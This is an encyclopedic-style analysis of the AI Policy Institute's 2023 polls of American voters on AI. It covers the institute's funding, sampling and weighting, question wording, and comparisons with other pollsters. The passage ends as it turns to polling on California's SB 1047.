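# The AI Policy Institute's 2023 polls on artificial intelligence and their critics

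## The institute, its aims and how the polls were run

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank and advocacy group that polls American voters about artificial intelligence (AI) and uses the results to argue for regulation. Daniel Colson, its executive director, launched it in August 2023 with a poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. AIPI then released polls almost monthly, and in most of them large majorities supported caution. Critics have objected to the wording of some questions, to the way AIPI built its headline figures, and to an advocate polling on its own cause. The debate often treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the public leans towards caution, that a particular percentage is accurate, and that the polls changed what lawmakers did.

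OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AIPI started the following year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which AIPI still mentions on its home page, and AIPI's first poll asked voters about a close paraphrase of it. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a post from the small research group AI Impacts, counted about 28 high-quality public surveys on AI that year.

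Before turning to polling, Colson co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. Colson also researched sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk. The biography AIPI issued at its launch lists no earlier survey work.

### Aims and money

AIPI was open about what the polling was for. In the press release for its first poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It wanted to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, which assumed an answer before the polling was done. It also planned to use polling to establish itself with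 lawmakers as an expert on AI safety. In the same release it conceded that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics", meaning that voters cared less about it than about other issues, whatever views they gave pollsters.

AIPI's wording of these aims changed slightly over the year. At launch it wrote that politicians had an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies". It changed this to "responsible AI policies" in its second release, then returned to the original phrase by the autumn. The sentence about pressuring lawmakers stayed in the boilerplate through December, so any journalist who read a release to the end would have seen the institute's purpose.

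An organisation that polls to demonstrate a point has a reason to choose questions likely to demonstrate it. That is grounds for reading the questionnaires closely, but it does not make the answers false. Advocacy is a common use of opinion research, and *What does the public think about AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists helping civil society groups to "advocate effectively" among the uses of such research.

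AIPI's website now describes it in more neutral terms, as "an independent research organization". Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, which does the lobbying. The split follows US tax law. As a 501(c)(3) charity, AIPI may lobby only within limits, while the Network, a 501(c)(4), may lobby much more freely. The two remain close. Jeffrey Starr, chief operating officer of both, described AIPI in a funding appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, as a survey research firm that also supports the Network's efforts.

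Little is public about who paid for the 2023 polls. AIPI named no donor in its releases that year, and the list of grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published for the second half of the year has no entry under AIPI's name. The fund, which later became AIPI's largest known source of money, organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and has long financed work on AI risk. Its *Initiative Committee* page lists $300,000 from Tallinn for AIPI in 2024. For a separate grant round that year, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommended grants of $142,000 for AIPI and $50,000 for Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI regulation that had been AIPI's partner in one of the 2023 polls. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $1,635,000 for AIPI.

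The Hack Foundation received all three sums. It began in 2016 as the legal home of a network of high-school programmers and is now the fiscal sponsor of hundreds of unrelated groups, lending them its charitable status and handling their administration. A sponsored project normally files no tax return of its own, so the usual way of checking a US charity's income is not much help here.

AIPI gives the fullest account of its funding in *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. It reported about $2.3 million in charitable funding over twelve months, roughly 70% of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the rest from individual donors. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events. According to the appeal, the backers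 of Colson's earlier company, Reserve, included Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In this later period, AIPI's main funder was one that worries about extreme risks from AI, but it remains unclear who its main funder was in 2023.

### The polls of 2023

AIPI's releases from August to December 2023 cover six samples. YouGov, a commercial polling company, surveyed the first two. AIPI then ran its own surveys, one of them jointly with Encode Justice and at least one through Lucid, an online marketplace where researchers buy access to survey respondents.

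| Fieldwork in 2023 | Who ran it | Sample | Published margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July | YouGov, for AIPI | 1,001 voters | ±3.3 points |
| 2–6 September | YouGov, for AIPI | 1,118 voters | ±3.2 points |
| 25–26 October | AIPI and Encode Justice, on web panels | 1,105 people in California | ±4.4 points |
| No dates in the release (executive order of 30 October) | AIPI, on Lucid | 1,132 registered voters | ±3.8 points |
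| 29–30 November | AIPI, online | 1,238 registered voters | ±3.9 points |
| 13 December | AIPI, online | 1,222 adults or voters | ±4.2 points |

AIPI published the results of each YouGov sample in two parts, so there are more press releases than polls. It reported the July interviews in its launch release on 9 August and in a second release on policy proposals. It reported the September interviews in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and then in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*.

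AIPI called the liability release its "third set of data", and *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* calls the California survey AIPI's "fourth poll", although the Californians were only the third group of people AIPI had questioned. The numbering is consistent if the September sample is counted twice, which leaves no room for an unlisted poll before late October. The later releases are not numbered, so the same check can't rule out unlisted polls in November and December.

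Three of the polls followed news events. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included testing and reporting requirements for the most powerful models. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* reported that 69% of voters supported the order, including 64% of Republicans, and 15% opposed it. In mid-November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. About a week later, AIPI's *New Poll: Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reported that 59% thought the turmoil increased the need for government regulation and 13% thought it reduced it.

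The third event was the political agreement reached on 8 December on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Five days later AIPI described the act's tiers and testing requirements to respondents and asked whether the EU should pass it. In AIPI's *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, 48% supported passage and 13% opposed it, which AIPI presented as a margin of nearly four to one. The ratio is correct, but it leaves out the 39% who took neither side, a large share for people who had just read a summary of the law.

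### Panels, weights and margins

All six surveys used online respondents. YouGov and Lucid both use opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The alternative is a probability-based panel, whose organisers invite households drawn at random, so nobody can volunteer. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research used one, AmeriSpeak, for an AI survey in the same month as the California poll, reported in *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI*. Probability panels cost more, and many of the people they invite decline, but the pollster knows each household's chance of selection, which is unknown with an opt-in panel.

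Pollsters try to correct the difference by weighting. Suppose people without a college degree are 60% of the electorate but only 40% of the sample. The pollster then counts each of them as one and a half people and each graduate as two thirds of a person. This corrects the balance on education, but it corrects other traits only to the extent that they correlate with education. It does nothing for a trait that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who take online surveys.

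AIPI weighted its polls to different targets. It weighted the executive-order survey to the projected 2024 electorate, a forecast, made a year ahead, of who would vote, and the California survey to the demographics of the 2020 general election. In toplines (the published questions with overall results) from January 2025, AIPI (2025) listed education, age, gender, race and the 2020 election results as weighting variables. For another later survey, taken on 3 May, it listed "survey engagement" and left out age. Weighting by survey engagement presumably corrects for people who take many surveys or take them carelessly.

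Weighting adds random error to a poll's results, because chance variation in a heavily weighted person's answer counts for more. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and the other half a weight of 0.5, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,250, or 800. The design effect is the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one, here 1.25.

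AIPI's published margins of error allow a rough estimate of this loss. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance would keep a result 95 times in 100. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest, at 0.98/√*n*, when *p* is one half. This gives 3.1 points for the 1,001 people polled in July, compared with AIPI's published 3.3, and 2.8 points for the 1,222 polled in December, compared with a published 4.2.

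If weighting explains the difference, each poll's effective sample size can be calculated from its margin of error. July's margin of 3.3 points gives (0.98/0.033)², or about 880 people. The other estimates are about 940 for September, 500 for California, 670 for the executive order, 630 for late November and 540 for December. AIPI questioned 221 more people in December than YouGov had in July, but its effective sample was smaller. The design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, was below 1.2 in both YouGov polls and between 1.7 and 2.2 in all four that AIPI ran.

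AIPI did not state in the releases how it or YouGov calculated the margins, so it is only a guess, though a fair one, that they include a design effect. *Views on AI* (2023), a YouGov survey from that June, gave ±2.6 points for 2,000 adults, where the simple formula gives 2.2. AIPI's margins were wider, but AP-NORC (2024) published a similar one, ±4.4 points "including the design effect", for 1,115 Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults. AIPI gave the same margin for a California sample of almost the same size. However, AP-NORC was surveying a small and hard-to-reach population, while AIPI was mostly polling ordinary voters.

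After AIPI took over from YouGov, the advocacy group ran its polls without an outside polling firm. YouGov had spent four or five days on each survey. AIPI finished its own in one or two, so it could ask about the events in OpenAI's boardroom while they were still news, but a one-day survey reaches only the people who happen to answer that day. YouGov maintains its own panel and commonly selects respondents to resemble the population before it weights them. Lucid, which supplied AIPI's respondents, passes on people from many panel companies and leaves more of the checking and balancing to the buyer. The larger design effects in AIPI's own polls are consistent with this, since a less balanced raw sample needs heavier weights. They are not in themselves a sign of bias, because heavy weighting can remove bias while reducing precision.

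AIPI also described its respondents inconsistently. In the December release, it called the same 1,222 people "U.S. adults" in one place and "voters" in another. Registered voters are older and better educated than adults in general, so the two labels refer to slightly different groups.

The margins of error matter little for most of the headline results. A lead of 69 to 15, for example, is far larger than any of them. The EU result is less clear. Support was 48% with a margin of 4.2 points, a range of about 44% to 52%, so the poll shows that supporters far outnumbered opponents but not whether a majority backed the act. Party breakdowns are less precise than the overall results. If Republicans made up a third of the effective sample in the executive-order poll, their 64% has a margin of about 6.6 points.

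All of these margins come from a formula for random samples, but the respondents were volunteers, so the margins hold only if the weights have made the volunteers resemble everyone else. Even then, they cover only chance differences between samples. They leave out the effects of question wording and order, respondents who click through without reading, and opinions that people form on the spot about a law they first heard of a minute earlier. The ±4.2 points on the EU AI Act describe how far the 48% might move if AIPI gave the same description to a new sample, and a different description could move it by much more.

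## What the questions asked and what the headlines said

AIPI's polls produced similar results throughout 2023. Far more voters were concerned about AI than excited by it, most wanted development to go more slowly, and few trusted the industry to regulate itself. Majorities also backed safety checks before release, legal liability for developers and some kind of federal regulator. The pattern continued after AIPI switched from YouGov to its own surveys. In October, AIPI found that about three times as many Californians were concerned as excited, and in December it reported that 75% of respondents wanted the government to restrict what companies can do when training AI models.

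What each percentage means depends on the wording of the question. AIPI linked to full toplines from its press releases, and AI Impacts copied the July questions and answers, some of them shortened, into its *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list it kept updating until January 2024. AI Impacts also marked the questions that AIPI asked after showing respondents "brief arguments". The July wording quoted below comes from that list, which leaves out the arguments. The best guide to them is the toplines for a later survey, dated 3 May and probably from 2024, in which AIPI repeated several July statements word for word.

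### How fast AI should develop

The first finding in AIPI's launch release was that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. No July question in AI Impacts' record has that pair of answers. AIPI asked about pace in three ways and about a pause in a fourth:

| Wording, July 2023 | Slower, or for a pause | Faster, or against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% | 10% |
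| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Agree or disagree that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

Someone at AIPI may have combined the 72% from the question without arguments with the 8% from the question that had them, but a typing error would explain the launch figure just as well. Both versions were in circulation on launch day. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) gave 72% and 8%, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% and 8%, the figures AIPI now shows on its home page. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a forum post about a different survey,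 gives 72% to 15% for what it calls a more detailed version of the question. The discrepancy is unresolved, but it doesn't change the direction of the result.

More seriously, the home page says that 82% "prefer slowing down the development of AI", but those people chose to "go slowly and deliberately". A voter who was content with the current pace could pick that answer, because the only alternative was to speed up and few people would reject an option described as deliberate. The 72% figure supports AIPI's claim better, because the question's wording matches the claim and no arguments came before it.

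Support also fell as the proposal became more drastic, from 82% for going slowly to 49% for a legally binding pause. AIPI reported the pause result fairly in its second release, *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, as "about half" in favour and a quarter against. But readers who saw only the launch figures would not have guessed that support for a binding pause was just short of a majority.

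The May toplines show how much question format can matter. AIPI asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, a forced choice with no middle or "not sure" option, and 83% of respondents said slower. Only 50% of the same people agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, while 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Some of that gap arises because "stopped" makes the second proposition stronger, and some because undecided people had to pick a side on the first question.

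The forced choice also hid a difference between the parties. Given only two options, 82% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans chose the slower one, but 43% of Democrats agreed with the statement about stopping or slowing, compared with 76% of Republicans. The party subsamples were small, but a gap of 33 points is too large to be due to chance.

### Catastrophe and extinction

AIPI asked voters how likely it was that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". According to AI Impacts, 28% said extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. AIPI added the first three answers to get 86%, the figure in the body of its launch release. The figure is 83% in the summary at the top of the same release and on AIPI's home page. No combination of the recorded answers adds up to 83%.

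Pollsters routinely add categories together, which is fine if the categories belong together. Here the scale, as AI Impacts transcribed it, had three degrees of "likely" and only one negative answer. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in fifty had no accurate option and might well have chosen "somewhat likely". The transcribed wording also sets no date and does not say how bad an event has to be to count as catastrophic. In AIPI's defence, its headline used the verb "could", which is weak enough to cover "somewhat likely". Counting only those who answered "extremely" or "very" likely would have given 53%, which is still a majority but a much less startling one.

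The extinction figure is harder to defend. AIPI wrote that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, but its poll measured how concerned they were about such a threat. In AI Impacts' record, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not concerned at all. AIPI's 76% is the sum of the first three groups. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* also reported the result as what voters "thought", while the Washington Examiner wrote that they had "expressed worry", which is closer to what they were asked.

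A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that a similar YouGov question from April 2023, which asked people how concerned they were about human extinction, did not separate how likely they thought it was from how bad it would be. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand may reasonably be "somewhat concerned", given the stakes. AIPI's question has the same ambiguity, so the 76% figure doesn't measure how many voters expect AI to threaten humanity, or even how many think it plausible. AI Impacts cautioned more generally that survey answers on extinction are "very sensitive to framing".

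AIPI asked a better question on the subject when it polled voters on a near-copy of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction; 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. The statement is about priorities, so a voter can agree with it without having any estimate of the risk.

Descriptions of general concern showed a milder version of the same habit. AIPI described 62% of voters as "primarily concerned" about AI, while Axios described them as "somewhat or mostly" concerned. AIPI's May toplines list the two levels separately, with 32% somewhat concerned and 26% mostly concerned.

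### Trust in executives and support for regulation

AIPI's 82% distrust figure comes from asking voters whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". In July, 82% agreed and 13% disagreed. The objection to this format is acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than considering the question. Survey designers usually deal with this by asking people to choose between two opposing positions.

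AIPI did that too, in the same survey. After brief arguments, 57% preferred government regulation and 18% preferred industry self-regulation, leaving 25% who chose neither. The ratio falls from about six to one to about three to one. The drop can't all be attributed to acquiescence, because a voter can distrust executives and also doubt that Washington would do better. But 57% is the relevant number for the claim that voters want the government to take over the job. It is close to the 56% who supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14% opposed one and, according to The Hill, 30% were unsure.

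Some evidence suggests that acquiescence does not explain most of the agreement. In July AIPI also showed respondents the statement "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence", and only 55% agreed, while 39% disagreed. People who were agreeing with everything would have agreed with that as well. The May survey provides a better check because one of its statements expressed indifference to AI rather than concern. Only 24% agreed that it didn't matter to them if AI had generated what they were reading or watching, and 66% disagreed. In the same survey, 73% agreed with the statement about executives, fewer than in July, and 14% disagreed.

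The policy questions had a different weakness. The AI Policy Institute reported that 64% of voters supported, and 13% opposed, a policy requiring licences for developers of advanced models, safety evaluations of all such models, and audits by independent experts. The question combined three policies, so a voter who liked audits but disliked licences had no way to express that. Licensing is the most contentious of the three because it lets a government decide who may build a model. The result shows support for the package but is weak evidence of support for licensing. A simpler proposal, that developers should have to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it, got almost the same result, 65% to 11%. Both questions came after brief arguments.

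The release called all this "overwhelming bipartisan support". However, it also reported that 58% wanted the federal government to regulate AI thoroughly, including only a plurality of Republicans. Republicans in that poll leaned towards regulation, but support from less than half of them is not "overwhelming".

### Open-source models and the September questions

In September AIPI asked about open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify. It found 47% against open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% in favour and 30% on neither side. AIPI put "Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models" in the title of its release, omitting the word "powerful", though less than half of voters were opposed.

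AIPI added a note to the release about its wording. In these cases, developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. AIPI reasoned that most respondents would not know the term, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision", which seems reasonable. In the May version, AIPI defined open-source models as ones "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". This is technically wrong, because nobody can run the trained model from the code without the weights, but it gives people the right idea of the consequences.

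The arguments are more open to criticism, if AIPI used much the same ones in September as in May. Respondents read that supporters think open-sourcing "democratizes AI" and spreads its benefits beyond a few entities, and that opponents think these models are becoming dangerous and that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons. Both sides are represented, but only the opponents' argument includes a concrete example. AIPI could have included one for openness, such as outside researchers being able to study a published model for safety problems. In May, 56% of respondents were against open-sourcing and 15% were in favour.

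Another September question was a forced choice between two positions. According to AIPI, 71% of voters said that the risks of AI are greater than its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% thought too much caution would reduce the chance of getting the benefits. But someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want caution. AI Impacts summarised the options as caution to reduce risks and avoiding too much caution, with no comparison of risks and benefits. If that is closer to the actual wording, the title's claim that voters "Say AI Risks Outweigh Benefits" goes beyond what they were asked. If AIPI's summary is closer, the first option combined two opinions, and nobody can tell which one the 71% were endorsing.

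The most loaded wording of the month concerned a dispute among AI policy specialists over whether to concentrate on harms that AI already causes or on larger ones that may come later. AIPI reported that voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" over "weaker known near term threats", by 46% to 22%. People who worry about bias, fraud or misinformation do not generally call these threats weak. Describing the near-term threats as weaker favored the other answer, yet fewer than half of the respondents chose it.

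One September result also seems to conflict with the July poll. AIPI found that 68% of voters thought companies advocating strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. Six weeks earlier, 82% had agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves. The two results can be reconciled, since a company that advocates strict controls is not asking to regulate itself. But they also suggest that many people had no settled view of AI companies and responded to how each question described them.

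### Rating a movement from one sentence

Effective accelerationism is a loose movement, mostly of technologists and investors, that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In its November poll, AIPI described the movement to voters and then asked their opinion of it. According to AIPI's release, the description said effective accelerationists believe "it's important to do everything possible to speed up AI technology" and think the benefits of doing so outweigh the risks. AIPI found that 13% of voters viewed them favourably and 65% unfavourably.

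Most respondents had probably never heard of effective accelerationists, so they were rating AIPI's description of them. The description is not false, and AIPI stated openly that voters gave their ratings "when informed" about the group. But it includes the movement's most extreme commitment, "everything possible", and none of its reasons, such as the hope that faster progress would cure diseases or raise living standards. Advocates of a pause would probably also be rated poorly if they were described as wanting to do everything possible to stop AI. The result is best read as another measure of how voters feel about speeding up AI, and it agrees with the others.

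### The charge of advocacy framing

A commenter on *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, the announcement of a 2023 demonstration, disliked the long questions in what appears to be one of AIPI's polls and said that many seemed "phrased to favor the cautiousness side somewhat". Pollsters and their critics sometimes use the term "push questions" loosely for questions worded to steer people to one answer. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to false choices and loaded language in a 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, not in AIPI's polls.

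The choice of topics partly supports the charge. AIPI said in its launch release that it would focus on preventing catastrophe, while most public discussion was about jobs. The July questions that AI Impacts recorded cover hacking, accidental catastrophe, extinction, military AI, and whether AI will make people dumber or undermine meaning in their lives. Respondents could answer that AI would make people smarter, and 17% did, but none of the recorded questions is about medicine, science or cheaper goods. Of the seven possible risks AIPI offered, AI being used to hack their personal data worried the most people, at 81%, but the launch release did not mention it.

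Colson's comments often went further than the data. "Crystal clear" appears in two of the releases and "loud and clear" in two more. The November poll asked only whether the upheaval at OpenAI changed the need for regulation, but in AIPI's release Colson presented the episode as proof to Americans that "we need aggressive public policy interventions now". In the second September release, Colson said voters were worried about AI advancing but "not about the U.S falling behind China". The release lists no findings about falling behind China. Its only finding that concerns China, that 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, suggests that voters were not indifferent.

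Some of the mistakes look more like haste than spin. The November release first says that a majority would hold both the developer and the user liable when someone commits a crime with AI, then lists as a key finding that voters blame "AI model developers, not end users". Several slips in the launch release made AIPI's case look weaker than it was, which an organisation carefully inflating its numbers would have avoided. The summary had 83% where the data had 86%. The release described support for a federal agency as "more than 3:1" when 56% to 14% is four to one, and the pace figure, if it was a mix-up, replaced 82% with 72%.

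The best reply to the charge is that AIPI's plainest questions also drew cautious answers. Leaving out every July item that followed arguments or asked people to agree with a statement, respondents still favored slowing down by 72% to 12%, a federal agency by 56% to 14% and a pause by 49% to 25%, and more were concerned than excited, by 62% to 21%. The questions with arguments did not produce consistently larger majorities, either. Government regulation got 57% with arguments, and the federal agency got 56% without them. The commenter who complained about the long questions had noticed this too, and doubted that different wording could reverse the results.

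Many of the longer questions also gave opposing arguments proper space. In the May survey, AIPI asked about banning exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries and gave each side three sentences. The case against a ban was that it would harm American innovation, give large companies an advantage and be difficult to enforce. Even so, 64% favoured a ban and 13% opposed it. Such questions are a reasonable defence of the polling, but AIPI wrote the arguments for both sides, and arguments of equal length may not be equally persuasive. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes how Colson later let Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, help write the questions for a California poll.

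AIPI also published its toplines, which it could have withheld. They let outsiders split the 86% and the 76% into their parts. They also include results that did little to support AIPI's case and were not in the launch release, such as the 39% of voters who said they did not feel afraid of AI. AI Impacts sensibly listed the polls among its "high-quality surveys" while noting that AIPI is "a pro-caution advocacy organization".

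## Whether other polls and other wordings give the same answer

Other pollsters, several of them before AIPI existed, asked Americans many of the same questions in 2023. Their results mostly agree with AIPI's about which side is larger, but the percentages often differ from AIPI's, and from each other, by ten or fifteen points.

### A pause, with and without arguments

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one. Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. Readers objected that the question mentioned no opponents of the pause.

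YouGov checked this about a week later with a split-sample test, giving randomly chosen groups different wordings of one question. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% after an introduction making the case for a pause, and 60% after short statements from both sides. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, at least for the versions it tried.

But the test was small. AI Impacts lists 1,000 respondents, so if YouGov divided them evenly, each group had about 333 people, and chance alone could produce a seven-point gap between two groups. The test therefore rules out a large effect from these introductions but not a modest one. Nearly the same pro-pause introduction that drew 61% in the test had drawn 69% eight days earlier, so the result varied more between the two polls than between the wordings in the test.

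Later in April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with its own interest in AI risk, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and it included the view of those others. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Rethink Priorities thought the framing might explain the drop, but it had also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov had not done on 3 April, and had drawn its respondents from a different panel. The result is almost identical to AIPI's in July, when 49% supported a legally enforced pause and 25% opposed it.

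### Opinions formed on the spot

Rethink Priorities worried that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because a pollster has asked. Its own results give some support to this worry. It found that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse, whereas Monmouth University had found 9% and 41% three months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, so more people chose an equal balance of good and harm. These differences seem unlikely to have changed the share of optimists so much if most people had a settled view of AI.

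Similar discrepancies persisted after AI became familiar. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs. In the Pew poll, 50% were concerned and 10% excited. The article attributes the difference to what people take "AI" to mean.

Answers about extinction vary just as much with how the question is asked. In YouGov's first poll, which gave no time frame, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities specified a time frame, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. When it asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. These results add to the doubts about what AIPI's 76% measured.

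The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction allows a closer comparison, because three pollsters used it or a close variant that summer. AI Impacts lists 55% agreeing and 18% disagreeing in a YouGov survey in June, 59% and 26% in one by Rethink Priorities, and 70% and 11% in AIPI's July poll. Agreement was at least 11 points higher in AIPI's poll than in the other two. YouGov also supplied AIPI's respondents, so the choice of panel probably doesn't explain the gap. AIPI polled voters rather than all adults, and its respondents may have answered other questions about AI's dangers first.

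AIPI's result on a federal agency for AI, by contrast, was similar to those of other polls. It found 56% in favour and 14% against. Monmouth had found 55% to 41%, Public First 50% to 23%, the progressive polling group Data for Progress 62% to 27% and Rethink Priorities 70% to 21%. Only the opposition in AIPI's poll was unusually low, because many of its respondents were unsure. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration, in very similar words, yet their figures for support differed by 15 points, which suggests that any one percentage is only a rough measure of opinion.

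### What a middle option does

In AIPI's July poll, 72% favored slowing AI down and 12% favored speeding it up, but the question had no option for keeping the current pace. A March 2023 poll by the polling company Public First included that option. According to AI Impacts, 33% of Public First's 2,052 respondents wanted to slow development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it.

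Timing may account for some of the gap, because Public First's survey came before the open letter. But the middle option was the most popular answer in that survey, and many of the people who chose it would presumably have picked a side if they'd had to. Supporters of slowing down outnumbered supporters of speeding up by three to one in Public First's poll and six to one in AIPI's, but only AIPI's poll supports the claim that a majority wanted a slowdown.

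In its 2023 AIMS survey of attitudes to AI and its moral status, the Sentience Institute asked people what they thought of the pace of AI development. Of the respondents, 49% thought it was too fast, 30% fine and 2.5% too slow, while 19% were uncertain. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to intervene, so these answers don't measure support for a policy.

The same survey also included a check on acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In it, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed such regulation when the institute asked about opposing it instead. Those shares add up to 108%, so some of the agreement must have come from the wording. Supporters still far outnumbered opponents, but 71% is probably several points too high.

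Later polls without a middle option got results close to AIPI's highest figure, the 82% who chose to "go slowly and deliberately". In the Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 rapid advancement, even though the question gave a reason for the rapid option, staying ahead of countries like China. It seems that any poll offering only "careful" and "fast" will get about 80% for "careful", so AIPI's 82% is reproducible but depends a good deal on the format.

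### Distrust of companies and of government

In July, AIPI asked people to agree or disagree with a statement expressing distrust of technology executives, and 82% agreed. A month earlier, Ipsos had asked whether people trusted the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly. According to AI Impacts' record, 83% did not and 15% did. Any tendency to agree would have raised the trusting share in the Ipsos poll, so its result is good evidence that the distrust was real.

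Distrust of tech companies varied with the question. Later in July, after several companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI", and 48% agreed while 42% disagreed. It is easier to trust companies to keep a public promise than to regulate an industry, but the more positive wording probably also raised agreement.

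Most people did not trust the federal government to regulate AI either. In the June Ipsos survey, 72% said they did not and 27% said they did. In an April 2023 Fox News poll, 76% of voters called federal regulation of AI very or somewhat important, but 59% had little or no confidence that the government could do it properly. In a much wider review, GovAI also found general support for regulation, along with "only low to middling trust" in technology companies.

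AIPI's 57% to 18% result for government regulation over self-regulation is therefore a preference between two regulators that most people distrusted, and doesn't show much confidence in the federal government. Ipsos also asked in April how large a role the government should have in overseeing AI, and 38% said major, 49% minor and 13% none. Yet 74% in the same survey supported requiring developers to obtain licences or certifications, which would give the government more than a minor role. Ipsos asked about licensing separately, which AIPI had not done, so its question is the better evidence that licensing was popular, at least when nobody had explained what a licence would involve.

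### Three descriptions of one California bill

The sharpest dispute over AIPI's wording concerned its 2024 polling on Senate Bill 1047, a California proposal to require safety plans from developers of the largest AI models. The American Prospect reported that the bill would apply only to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, and that the state's attorney general could sue if a developer neglected precautions and its model then caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

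The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned the first poll on the bill in May. *California Likely Voter Survey* reports 77% support. AIPI followed with a poll in July, and the toplines are in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In August the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a very different result from the polling firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives that result with the full wording.

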